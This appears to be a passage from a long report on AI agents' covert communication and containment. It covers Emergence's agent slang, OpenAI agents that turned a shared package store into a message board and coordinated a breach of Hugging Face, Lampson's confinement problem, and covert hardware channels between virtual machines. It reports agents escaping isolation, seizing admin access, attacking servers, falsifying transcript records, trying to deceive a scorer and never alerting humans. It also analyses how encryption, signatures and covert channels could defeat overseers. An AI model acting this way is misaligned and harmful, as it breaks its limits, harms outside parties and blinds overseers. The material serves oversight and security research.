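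Similar confusion followed an experiment by Emergence, a New York company that develops AI agents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's platform, a simulated world that runs for weeks at a time. The agents have more than 120 tools and receive real weather and news. In September 2026, the company reported that agents there had developed expressions of their own. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) was one of many alarmed reports.

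The findings came from the platform's second run, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026). Emergence placed 80 agents in eight worlds for 16 days. The agents in seven of the worlds all ran on the same model, and those in the eighth ran on a mix of models. The agents could earn money and gain or lose reputation. They made more than 850,000 model calls, or over 660 per agent per day. Human reviewers read messages from the first days and judged whether they could follow them.

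| Model behind the agents | Messages that reviewers could not follow |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | about 55% |
| OpenAI's GPT | about 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude | over 40% |
| DeepSeek | about 20% |
| Qwen and Mistral | few; mostly readable |

Many of the expressions concerned trust. "Cold read" meant a check by someone with no stake in the outcome, and appeared 1,472 times in the mixed world. "Clean null" meant that an agent had looked for a signal and confirmed that there was none. Agents running on Mistral's model used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn that others would hold an agent's past actions against it. One Claude agent praised a document that had survived three independent reviews as "a paper that ate three cold hands", which is baffling until one learns what a cold read is.

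SmarterArticles concludes that the agents were compressing their language and had not created a cipher. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, agrees that Emergence did not show agents inventing a new language or deliberately hiding their conversations. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and others used technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. Nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

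Andrea Baronchelli, who has studied for twenty years how groups settle on shared words, found the result unsurprising. In the simple models he began with, agents meet in pairs, propose names for an object and adjust to what they hear. The group can eventually settle on one name, although no agent sees the whole group or plans the outcome. Experiments with people in 2015, and later with language models, produced shared conventions in the same way. An expression is also more likely to spread if it saves agents from repeating an explanation. The models in Emergence's towns were commercial products, so new vocabulary can evidently arise without changing a model's weights.

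The percentages need more caution than the examples. Emergence ran each world only once, and its agents copied expressions from each other, so ten agents in one world are closer to a single observation than to ten. The gap between Gemini and Qwen may be due as much to chance as to differences between the models. The reviewers were also outsiders, who might struggle with many of a hospital's or a trading desk's internal messages too, and the reported figures include no such comparison. Emergence had promised to release the full transcripts but had not yet done so when SmarterArticles wrote, so nobody else could check the analysis. In *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), the research funder Schmidt Sciences introduced GlossoGen, a platform it has supported for studying how agents' communication evolves. Repeated runs on such a platform could show how reliably slang appears.

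Slang becomes easier for an overseer to decode as the record grows, because every new use of "cold read" gives another clue to its meaning, and the earliest uses may include an explanation. Collecting more well-encrypted messages doesn't help the overseer read any of them. But slang can disrupt everyday monitoring more than encryption does, because it appears in ordinary work. A monitor that blocked every message Emergence's reviewers couldn't understand would have stopped about half of the messages in some of these towns.

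### What developers' written rules can achieve

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. Under the version it published in January 2026, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, where safety means not undermining appropriate human oversight. This priority is general, so it also applies to messages between agents, but it doesn't make encryption wrong in itself. Claude could encrypt an owner's password so that a website's operator couldn't read it, as long as the owner still could. Asking another agent to delete its logs would break the rule, even if Claude asked in plain English.

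Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) quotes one line from it: "[I]f humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it." This principle applies to any message people can't understand, whatever its purpose, so a strict reading would count against the slang in Emergence's towns as well as a secret channel. It is broader than Anthropic's rule but harder to apply, because an agent can usually tell whether it is trying to hide something but may not notice that its shorthand has become obscure. The line also doesn't cover what an agent should do when another agent sends it something unreadable. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, according to the trade publication THE Journal, and planned to revise it before using it to guide development from 2027.

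If training on such a rule works, an agent offered a secret channel will refuse it and perhaps report the offer. The rule also gives people who read logs a standard, so they can act on an attempt to evade oversight before it causes harm.

But a developer can apply a rule only to the models it trains. On Moltbook, agents could run on models from different companies, with instructions written by their owners, and people could post in an agent's name. Even if 99 percent of 200,000 agents refused to join a private channel, 2,000 would still accept, and a channel needs only two. A rule also doesn't help anyone detect the agents that break it.

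Microsoft's report *AI Safety Can't Wait*, which Baronchelli also discusses, calls for independent evidence of what agents do, since a model can write one thing and do another. It argues that developers should not give advanced agents more autonomy in research unless they can monitor those agents. Baronchelli adds that overseers will have to read agents' words alongside their actions to learn what the words have come to mean.

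## The OpenAI agents' message board of 2026

In the spring of 2026, agents at OpenAI set up a message board inside systems that the company meant to isolate the agents from one another. By July they were using it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents wrote nearly all their messages in text that an overseer could read, but OpenAI did not discover its part in the attack until a week after the attack ended.

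### From one note to a message board

OpenAI trains and tests agents in closed-off computing environments called sandboxes. Agents there often need to install software, so the company gave them access to Artifactory, a program that stores copies of software packages. Many sandboxes shared the same Artifactory store and login details, which let agents save files as well as fetch them.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 12 May an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not access. It left a note in a shared store that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find notes like this and add their own. Nobody had built the store to carry messages, so using it this way made it a covert channel, even though the messages were in plain English.

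Agents later gained administrator control of the store, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the store offline and replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased every message. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a way to leave messages in folder names. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed. Erasing the board did not change the model's weights, so the model may have kept a habit of looking for such a board.

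### How the board led to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that were allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board.

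OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the main board to late on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

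Within hours, the agents had worked out what the flags were. They could have passed by submitting them, because OpenAI was not running an automated check on how the flags were obtained. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer.

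The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed online and posted them to the board. The attack began in earnest the next day, and about 700 agents eventually took part. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private collections of source code. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with this kind of test.

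Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them continued anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of telling a human. They found between three and six, and none of them told one. Some agents asked for permission on the board. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person.

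### How readable the messages were

The first message on the main board was a single line:

```
zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA
```

Agents started their messages with "zz" so that the messages would appear first in a list. The sender then asks for help and identifies its target program and the flaw it had to use. "No consumer" means no other part of the program uses the faulty output, so the flaw has no further effect. A stranger could see that the sender wanted help and ideas, but would need the task description to understand the problem.

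Most of the messages were in this kind of dense English shorthand. Between 7 and 13 July, agents posted about 37,400 messages sharing information or ideas and about 19,300 containing questions or requests. Wijk and colleagues found many of the messages hard to interpret without context. Other agents often seemed to understand them immediately, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. As with the slang in Emergence's simulated towns, an investigator could work out the meaning by finding out what the sender had been doing.

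At least 87 percent of the board's roughly 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, which looked secretive because they appeared as long strings of random-looking characters. Most of these strings were encoded, which is different from encryption. Encoding rewrites data by a public rule, usually so that a particular system can carry it, and anyone who knows the rule can reverse it without a key.

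The agents mostly used Base64, a standard encoding that represents any data with 64 ordinary characters. It divides the data into groups of six binary digits and gives each group a character:

```
text         H         i         !
binary       01001000  01101001  00100001
regrouped    010010  000110  100100  100001
Base64       S       G       k       h
```

"SGkh" is "Hi!" in Base64, which any programmer can decode in a moment, although it looks as meaningless as an encrypted message. If the sender had encrypted the text first, decoding the Base64 would produce only the encrypted version.

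The agents had a practical reason to encode files. Each entry on the board could hold only a short piece of text, so they compressed their files, encoded the result and cut it into pieces. Many had programs that did this for them. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files posted up to 19 July and decoded 4,489 of them. The most common types were:

| Type of file | Decoded | Incomplete or corrupted |
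|---|---|---|
| Compressed archives | 3,684 | 1,103 |
| Python and JavaScript programs | 402 | 31 |
| Structured data (JSON) | 165 | 20 |
| Plain text | 120 | 0 |

The researchers could not decode 1,366 files, which they classed as incomplete or corrupted, though a few may have been in formats they did not recognise. Compressed archives failed most often, probably because a missing piece can make everything after it unreadable, and because larger files had more pieces to lose. Decoding a file was only the first step to understanding it, and the researchers inspected or ran only a small share of the files.

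### Signatures that hid nothing

On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted to accidentally posting under another agent's name and triggering an action it had not intended. Anyone could post to the board under any name, and a second agent raised the concern that someone might impersonate an agent on purpose. Agents then began to sign important messages.

In a toy version of a digital signature, the author publishes the numbers 3 and 33 as one key and keeps another, 7, secret. To sign the message "2", the author raises 2 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and attaches the remainder. A reader raises the signature to the power of 3 and again keeps the remainder:

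```
author signs:    2^7  = 128       remainder 29
reader checks:   29^3 = 24,389    remainder 2
```

The result matches the message, so the reader can conclude that someone with the secret key signed it. If another agent had changed the message to "5", the check would still give 2, which would reveal the change. Real keys are much longer. The agents used a standard scheme that relies on different mathematics but also has a secret key and a public key.

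A signature proves who wrote a message but doesn't hide its contents, so an overseer can read the signed message "2" as easily as the intended reader can. Simmons showed in the 1980s that some signatures can carry a second, hidden message, but the investigators reported no sign of this on the board.

The first public key appeared at 07:33, and within two and a half hours at least 19 agents had posted one. By the end of the day, they had signed 429 messages. The agent that posted the first key was coordinating much of the remaining work, and Wijk and colleagues think it wanted other agents to know which orders to stop or proceed really came from it. But nothing linked an agent's first key to its identity, so an agent could claim any name not yet registered. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

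The signatures could have made an overseer's work easier, because they provided evidence that the same author had written a series of messages on a board where anyone could use any name.

### The little that agents did encrypt

Wijk and colleagues discussed only one use of cryptography, signatures, but their list of decoded files includes 28 of a type called "openssl_salted", less than 1 percent of the total. The name matches the format that OpenSSL, a common encryption program, uses for files locked with a password. The researchers had decoded these files but did not say whether anyone had managed to read their contents.

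OpenAI describes two other cases. During the attack, agents encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive before uploading it in five parts to a public Hugging Face page. Agents also left an encrypted copy of a stolen key in Artifactory, along with what another agent would need to decrypt it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found both and used them to regain administrator access. Anyone else who could read that part of Artifactory, including OpenAI's staff, could also have decrypted the key.

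Hugging Face had to deal with much more encryption, because the agents had encrypted many of the programs and instructions they used in the attack. According to the company's timeline, which Schneier quotes, its investigators deciphered most of this material with the help of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. They had also obtained some of the agents' logs from an outside computer that the agents had taken over as a base. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, that the investigators found after reconstructing the encryption key.

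Investigators also need a model whose safeguards don't block their work. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers because the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude models treated analyzing an attack like trying to launch one. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI turned off the model's cybersecurity filters for them.

### Why readable text was not enough

OpenAI had several chances to act on what its staff saw. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the first board, and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists both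 episodes among the signs the company missed.

After the outage in July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the store. They closed the weaknesses they had found, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the board or appreciate its significance. At the time, OpenAI mainly monitored the reasoning text of agents that helped its staff write code, and did much less monitoring of research tests like this one.

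The company's eventual discovery came from a security alert and the investigation that followed, again not from reading the messages. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI detected unusual account activity connected with Artifactory. While investigating, staff found stolen Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

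The messages took far more work to understand than to notice. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of access to its models. They had the text of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for a team of three to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis.

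Those agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one agent in the attack had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, but the analysis did not make clear that the description was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them, though they found no case of this.

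The transcripts were not completely reliable, because in about 7 percent of them an agent had falsified the record of at least one action. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests that the agents had run in the hope of deceiving the imaginary scorer. The researchers found no evidence that agents had manipulated their reasoning to deceive the scorer, and the agents often wrote openly about cheating in that reasoning.

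### What training had rewarded

OpenAI also tried to find out where the agents had learned to do this by reviewing reasoning and actions from millions of past training and test runs, including one of the training runs that led to the research model. During that run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

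OpenAI thinks the behaviour began with legitimate training, which teaches its models to divide work among several agents and exchange information through an official tool. Some agents then looked for ways to do the same without the tool. An agent might leave a note for itself in a shared system, and a second agent that found it might infer that others were present and reply. When this helped the agents complete their tasks, training rewarded it.

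This resembles the experiments with banned words, where reward also strengthened whatever worked. But OpenAI did not penalise these agents for readable messages, so they had no training pressure to hide what they wrote from the company. That may be one reason why so much of it was in English.

In response, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of reasoning text to cover the training and testing of its leading models, and aims to extend it to every model with access to tools. The monitors look for behavior such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around security. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also building a way to stop a test automatically when nobody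 answers.

OpenAI says its new monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved the monitors after studying this incident, and a different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch. Alerts also help only if people act on them, and on 27 June people saw the board and decided to let the test continue. The rule about pausing may therefore matter as much as the monitors.

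### Analysis: what if the agents had encrypted the board?

The investigators never faced a fully encrypted board, so any account of what they could have recovered from one is inference. Suppose the agents had encrypted every message and file with a sound method, and everything else had happened the same way.

If the agents had encrypted their entries, investigators could still have seen activity grow from 8 July and peak on 11 July, but they could not have distinguished a request for help from a stolen password. The encrypted entries might not have looked suspicious, because most of the real entries already looked random. To tell encrypted entries from real ones, an overseer would have had to reassemble the files, try to decode them and notice that the results never made sense.

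**The agents' transcripts** would have been the best source if the messages had been encrypted, because the readable text would usually have remained in the logs at each end, as with end-to-end encryption. OpenAI found most of the relevant transcripts by searching for the board's location, which encryption would not have changed. In a random sample of 100 messages, Wijk and colleagues traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and another six to a particular agent. If the agents had composed encrypted messages in the same way, investigators might have recovered roughly nine out of ten from the senders' transcripts.

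The readers' transcripts could have supplied some of the messages missing from the senders'. If each transcript had an independent 7 percent chance of missing a given message, the sender's transcript and one reader's would both miss it about 0.5 percent of the time (0.07 × 0.07). The real figure would be higher, because technical resets affected many agents at once and a large group stopped running at the same time on 12 July.

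Encryption would also have made it harder for investigators to tell how much activity was missing from the transcripts they received. OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts. The researchers searched these for messages from the board and found that they covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI later put the share at about 30 percent. If the board had been encrypted, the researchers could have searched for the encrypted text instead, but only if the transcripts included it. If an agent had used a program that encrypted and posted a message without displaying the result, they could not have matched the post to a transcript this way.

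The files would have been the greatest loss. An agent can tell a program to pack, encrypt and send a file without displaying its contents, so the transcript might contain only the file's name. Most of the 4,489 files the researchers decoded could have stayed unreadable unless OpenAI had kept copies of the originals or found the key.

How easily OpenAI could have found the keys would have depended on how the agents shared them. Agents that are supposed to be isolated have trouble agreeing on a secret, and this board grew quickly because any agent that found it could read it and join. If the agents had posted a shared key openly, OpenAI could have used it too. If they had given the key only to newcomers who asked, OpenAI could have sent an agent to ask, since newcomers had no reliable way to prove who they were. Stricter admission would have kept out some overseers, but also some of the agents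 that made the board useful.

The agents could have avoided sharing a secret by using public-key encryption, in which each agent would have its own pair of keys. Nineteen of them used similar pairs for signatures. The command that created a private key would probably appear in the transcript, but the key itself might exist only in a file inside the sandbox. To be able to decrypt the messages, OpenAI would have needed to save the sandbox's files as well as the transcripts.

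Group messages would have been easier to recover than private ones, because any recipient's key would open them. If investigators had found half of the private keys, chosen at random, they could have read half of the messages sent to a single agent. For messages sent to five agents, the share would be:

```
1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97
```

The agents' behaviour suggests that they would have been careless with keys. They left one encrypted secret next to the means of decrypting it, and Hugging Face reconstructed another key. But Wijk and colleagues found that these agents rarely showed interest in hiding from people, so their carelessness is weak evidence of how agents that wanted to hide would behave. Such agents might delete their keys or change them often.

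Investigators could have discovered the attack from the agents' reasoning text even if they had recovered no messages. Agents wrote openly about joining the attack and what they hoped to find. OpenAI's new monitors read this reasoning as the agents produce it, so encrypting the board would not have stopped the monitors from raising an alarm. This protection would be weaker with a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

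Encryption would also have left the researchers with only the agents' transcripts, and so with fewer ways to catch a false account. Because they could read the board, when a transcript was incomplete or an agent had falsified part of it, they could compare it with what the agent had told others there.

Hugging Face would have been in a worse position than OpenAI, because it had no access to most of the agents' reasoning. It relied on its own systems' records and the logs it had retrieved from the agents' base. If the agents had protected their keys better, Hugging Face might have had to wait for the developer's transcripts to learn what the agents had taken, and for the first week after the attack it did not know which developer to ask.

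## The confinement problem from 1973 to OpenAI's hardware test of 2026

OpenAI could take the agents' message board offline because the board depended on one shared store. But programs on the same computer also share a processor, memory and disks, which they can't run without. Since 1973, computer scientists have asked whether anyone can stop a program from communicating through these shared resources. In 2026, agents at OpenAI showed how hard this is by passing test secrets between systems that the company had designed to keep the agents apart.

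### Lampson's question

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can block access to everything the program doesn't need, but the program has to read some of the data to do its job, and it might pass that data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. Wrong results are evidence that a program does its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign. He wanted a method that would stop any program from leaking, even if it also stopped some honest programs from working.

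An AI developer is in the customer's position. An agent needs code, data and sometimes passwords to do its work, and the developer wants to stop it from passing them to another agent or to someone outside.

Lampson listed the leaks he could think of and sorted them into three kinds of channel:

| Kind of channel | Lampson's example | A similar case with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A temporary file that the owner can check for | The package store that became a message board |
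| Legitimate | The bill for running the program | A status report whose wording carries a second message |
| Covert | The program's effect on the computer's speed | Signals sent through shared hardware |

Lampson used "covert" only for channels that nobody intended for information of any kind. Security researchers now usually count storage channels as covert too.

Permissions don't solve the problem because the owner has to receive a bill, so the customer can't block it. If the customer would accept any amount from $100.00 to $100.99, the program can choose among 100 amounts and send the owner more than 6 bits. Lampson thought a stricter format could reduce a bill's capacity to a few bits or tens of bits, but that reducing it to zero would take more drastic measures.

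### Rules for a confined program

Lampson's first rule was that a confined program must remember nothing from one job to the next. A developer can clear an agent's notes, but a model in training still breaks this rule because its weights change in response to the tasks it attempts.

A program with no memory would be safe if it never called another program. Lampson considered this impractical, because even reading a file or taking turns on the processor involves the operating system. He therefore let a confined program call other programs if they were also confined or the customer trusted them. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it. Its designers then have to find and block every channel, and Lampson doubted that they could do this rigorously for even a moderately complex system.

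Lampson proposed letting the customer decide what goes into legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, and the program's owner could accept or reject it but not change it. For a covert channel, the customer would specify how the program should appear to behave, and the operating system would enforce this by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity. Lampson warned that enforcement might be inefficient. If the customer could accept some leakage, a less wasteful option was to limit how much information the channel could carry.

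### What a speed limit protects

Later security work has often aimed to slow leaks, which is easier than stopping them. The check that Rinberg and colleagues designed for AI servers, for instance, slows the theft of a model's weights.

How much protection a limit gives depends on the size of the secret. Suppose that a developer has reduced a channel to 1,000 bits a second:

```
one terabyte of weights:   8 × 10^12 bits / 1,000  =  8 × 10^9 seconds  ≈  250 years
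a 256-bit key:             256 bits / 1,000        ≈  0.26 seconds
```

Much slower channels can still leak a key within a working week:

| Secret | 1,000 bits a second | 1 bit a second | 8 bits an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 0.26 seconds | 4 minutes | 32 hours |
| Page of text (2,000 characters) | 16 seconds | 4.4 hours | 83 days |
| Terabyte of weights | 250 years | 250,000 years | 114 million years |

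A slow channel therefore protects a model's weights but not the passwords and keys around them. The figure for weights assumes a single channel. A thousand channels, each leaking a different part of the model, would leak all of it in about three months, although someone would have to receive and reassemble the parts.

A short key can give access to everything it protects. If a developer keeps an encrypted backup of a model on an outside server, a thief who has already copied the backup needs only the 256-bit key to read it. Two agents could also share a new key over a slow hidden channel, then use it to encrypt large files and exchange them through an ordinary shared folder. An overseer would see the files but couldn't read them. If the agents instead created the key over an ordinary network, they could compare a short code over the hidden channel to check whether the network's operator had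 interfered.

Adding noise slows a channel down but doesn't close it. If the receiver misreads a share p of yes-or-no signals at random, each signal can carry at most:

```
C = 1 − p × log2(1/p) − (1 − p) × log2( 1/(1 − p) )
```

A receiver that gets 40 percent of the signals wrong does little better than tossing a coin, but each signal still carries up to 0.029 bits. At 1,000 signals a second, a key could get through in about 9 seconds. The capacity falls to zero only when the receiver is wrong exactly half the time. Lampson had already pointed out that a suitable code will get a message through reliably however small the program's effect on the computer, as long as it isn't zero.

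### Why one bit might be enough

Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford, who also worked on perfectly secure steganography, argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (June 2026) that agents able to coordinate may not even need enough channel capacity for a key. He returns to Lampson's customer but assumes that the program and its owner are both agents that can reason about what the other will do.

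Suppose the program handles a loan applicant's file. The customer can check that the bill is plausible but not that it is exactly right, so the program can leak one bit through the bill. An ordinary program has no reason to leak one bit of the file rather than another, but an agent can work out which fact would do the most damage, such as whether the applicant is likely to default. If the receiving agent would think of the same question, the two don't have to use the channel to agree on it, and the single bit can carry the answer.

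The limit on information still holds in this example, because only one bit gets out. But that bit may do almost as much harm as the whole file. Schroeder de Witt concludes that limiting how much information gets out doesn't by itself limit the harm.

Schroeder de Witt partly agrees with the possible objection that this is only compression, with the agents' shared knowledge serving as a codebook, and points out that the classical limits already allow for any code. He is concerned with how the sender decides what to keep. An agent can choose the fact that will cause the most harm, whereas the usual argument that small leaks cause little harm assumes that nobody makes that choice.

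He accepts that a capacity limit does limit harm under any one of three conditions:

- The sender does not act strategically.
- The agents have too little in common to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Stealing a model's weights means transferring trillions of bits, so an ordinary limit on data transfer speed can satisfy the last condition. But revealing a medical diagnosis or whether a person belongs to a protected group may take one bit or less.

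### How well the argument holds up

The condition about entropy is hard to meet. If 5 percent of applicants default, the answer to "Will this person default?" has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the developer would have to reduce the channel's capacity below that for each applicant. Even then, some harm could get through. An answer that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit. A channel that delivers it with a 1.3 percent chance of error has a capacity of 0.9 bits, which satisfies the condition, but the receiver will be right almost 99 percent of the time. The condition as stated is too generous, and Schroeder de Witt says elsewhere in the note that the channel would have to carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

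Some evidence supports the assumption that agents can settle on the same question. He cites studies in which language models converged on conventions without discussing them. But in Shirnin and Kudelya's test, most models did badly once their signals had to be discreet, even though the receivers knew the options. An agent that notices a slightly odd bill has to guess both that it is a signal and which of many possible questions it answers. Two agents that had worked together or trained on similar tasks would have a much better chance.

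The receiver must also already be able to do the harm. One bit can choose between two prepared plans, and 10 bits can choose among 1,024, but the bits don't supply the plans or the means to carry them out. An agent that can transfer money might need only a signal to start, but the same signal would be nearly useless to an agent that can only edit a draft. This fits Schroeder de Witt's recommendation that developers design systems so that undetected communication can't cause unacceptable harm.

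His most doubtful claim is that greater capability will help agents more than overseers. He argues that better monitors mainly detect messages and reduce capacity, while more capable agents get better at using the remaining capacity to coordinate their actions. But a more capable overseer could also predict which actions would be dangerous and block them. He is more convincing when he argues that an overseer can pose as an accomplice to find out whether a secret channel exists, but not if the agents can verify each other's identities. The agents on OpenAI's message board had only begun to use signatures, and any newcomer could still join.

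The note contains no experiment in which agents did serious harm with a single bit, but it shows that a developer who reports a leak of "only" a few bits has left out what agents could use those bits to decide.

### Secrets passed through shared hardware

Developers commonly confine agents in virtual machines. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer but runs on a physical one, called the host. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) explains that a virtual machine has to share resources with its host to be useful. People need to see its screen and move files in and out, and they usually want the agent to have some network access.

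OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October 2026) describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, and the models included GPT-6 Astra Cyber, which OpenAI had not yet released, according to 凤凰网's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026). OpenAI also gave the models source code, configuration details and information about known weaknesses, according to *Agent是关不住的* (2026) from the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

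In one test, agents ran in separate virtual machines on the same host, with no network connection to each other and no file that both could write to. Researchers asked them to exchange synthetic secrets, and they succeeded through hardware that the virtual machines shared. Agents in other tests communicated through several other shared resources. Most of these channels were slow and hard to use, but even a channel carrying one bit a second could leak a key in about four minutes.

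According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, the agents got around the isolation "when asked", not on their own initiative. In most of the tests, researchers had named the channel or supplied the code for using it. In one test, they gave the agents only a broad list of weaknesses, and the agents built a channel, agreed on a code and exchanged the information.

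That last test is the most informative, because agreeing on a scheme seemed to be the main obstacle in earlier experiments on secret collusion. But each agent knew that another was trying to reach it, which agents in ordinary work might not know. Pinheiro (2026), in *AI Covert Communication Channels*, distinguishes inventing a code, discovering a channel and exploiting a channel that people already know about, and puts OpenAI's result mainly in the last group. Security researchers had already used similar means to move data between virtual machines in the cloud, and the new finding was that agents could do it too.

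Tom's Hardware warns that an attacker who hijacked an agent on a shared cloud server could in theory use the same technique, and that network monitoring would not detect it. An overseer who read every message would also miss it, although the agents' commands and reasoning might reveal that they were building a channel.

According to 虎嗅网, agents in the exercise also escaped from a virtual machine, ran code on the host and then used an internal service to get limited internet access. This route is faster than a hardware channel, so an agent that can use it has little need for one.

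### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI ran these tests after an ordinary training task went wrong. On 20 September, an internal research model had to identify a person from clues in a blog. When its search stalled, it used a gap in the network filter to contact an outside chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer responded about 3 minutes later, 凤凰网 reports. But the automatic stop didn't work as intended, and the model kept running for about two and a half hours until staff ended the run. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after strengthening its containment.

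The company patched software, tightened its networks and changed its monitoring. It now combines several barriers, including virtual machines and restrictions on access to its cloud services. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company's frontier models no longer reach the live internet during training. They practise searching and browsing on stored web pages instead.

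Offline training doesn't separate two agents on the same host, but a secret that passes between them does less damage if neither can send it outside. The isolation isn't complete, because OpenAI still needs connections to run and monitor its experiments and has to prevent agents from using them. Lampson's customer had the same difficulty with the operating system. A model trained on stored pages also can't learn from them how a live service would respond to something new.

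In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, much faster than the earlier two and a half hours. A channel of 1,000 bits a second could still leak more than 130 keys in those 35 seconds. OpenAI also continues to test its containment with its strongest models, which should find some channels before agents misuse them. Lampson's doubt about finding all of them still applies, and each new model may find channels that its predecessors missed.

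### What the defences cost

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, which makes them hard to remove. Computers share hardware because sharing makes them faster or cheaper, so a developer who closes a channel usually gives up some of that benefit.

Putting each agent on its own physical computer removes channels through a shared processor. If each agent normally uses a tenth of a machine, the developer may need ten times as many machines. It would be cheaper to let agents on the same task share a machine and separate only those that have no reason to communicate. Separate machines can still leak, though very slowly. Pinheiro describes a 2015 experiment at Ben-Gurion University in which one computer signalled to another by changing its own temperature. The signal carried 1 to 8 bits an hour over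 distances of up to 40 centimetres. Moving the machines further apart would defeat that method, but the agents must also not share a disk or a network service.

Fixed timing hides how long a job really took. Suppose most jobs take 1 second and the slowest takes 10. If the system releases every result after exactly 10 seconds, the delay reveals nothing, but a typical job now takes ten times as long. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that controls processor time in a similar way, giving each agent predetermined slices. A slice is wasted if its agent has nothing to do and no other agent can use the time.

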